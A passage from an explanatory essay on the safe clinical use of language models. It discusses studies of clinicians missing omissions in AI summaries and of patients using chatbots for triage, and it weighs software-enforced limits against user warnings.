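Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. *CARE* (2026) tested whether warnings help by having three clinicians review 75 documents in total, some with flags marking possible omissions and invented content. The share of true omissions identified by either the clinician or a flag rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. Part of this increase is automatic, since a flagged omission counted even if the clinician ignored it, and clinicians highlighted only about half of the flagged items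 themselves. But when GPT-5 checked 70 of the edited summaries, editing had reduced the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags.

### Patients who leave things out

Members of the public lack a doctor's knowledge and usually have no second reader. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, such as a web search.

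When the models received the scenarios directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People using the models did no better on either task than people who chose their own source.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The three models are now old, and a newer one might ask for the missing facts. But the problem is hard to solve by mapping where a model is safe to use. A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters can't tell that a description without it is incomplete, so the people who need a warning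 like "do not rely on this if important symptoms are missing" can't follow it.

A test with complete, well-written cases therefore can't establish a safe operating domain for patients who type their own descriptions. The error rate has to be measured with ordinary people using the system, as Bean and colleagues recommend doing before anyone deploys such a model to patients.

### Warnings and limits built into the software

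Software can apply a limit every time, however tired or hurried the user is, so it is the better choice when a program can detect the relevant feature and an error would do serious harm. Utah's list of permitted drugs works this way, and software could handle abbreviations in discharge documents similarly. A program can find them before the model writes anything, expand those on a list approved by the hospital, and leave the rest as the doctor wrote them. Doctors would then no longer have to catch abbreviation errors, which they mostly miss.

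Such limits lose more correct answers than warnings do, as the first table shows, and they work only on features that somebody has recorded. People can also bypass them. If a hospital's tool refuses a patient's question, the patient can ask a public chatbot, which may have no such limit. Users may also take a refusal as a sign that nothing is wrong, as clinicians seem to have done with withheld predictions, so the software should state plainly that it has not assessed the case.

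Warnings are suitable when safe use depends on something only a person can judge, such as whether a patient seems too frail for the standard treatment. They are also suitable when testers suspect a failure regime but haven't confirmed it, or when blocking the system would leave the user with no better source of help. But they have to be few. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reports that frequent false alarms added to clinicians' work and that displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. The flags in the *CARE* experiment averaged 25 per document, which may help explain why they changed so little.

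Neither approach catches everything, so Greengrass argues for also limiting the harm an unnoticed error can cause. A wrong suggestion should not be able to settle a diagnosis or start a treatment by itself, and clinicians should not treat the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. In the wrist X-ray example, the follow-up call to every cleared patient is meant to limit this harm.

An operator also has to test how people apply the boundary in practice. Even a limit enforced by software may depend on what staff enter. If they record 10 of the 100 unusual cases as ordinary, the system will answer 910 cases and get about 21 wrong, an error rate of 2.3% instead of 2.0%. If the limit is only a warning to users, the operator can measure these mistakes by giving users cases from both sides of the boundary and counting how many they wrongly submit to the system.
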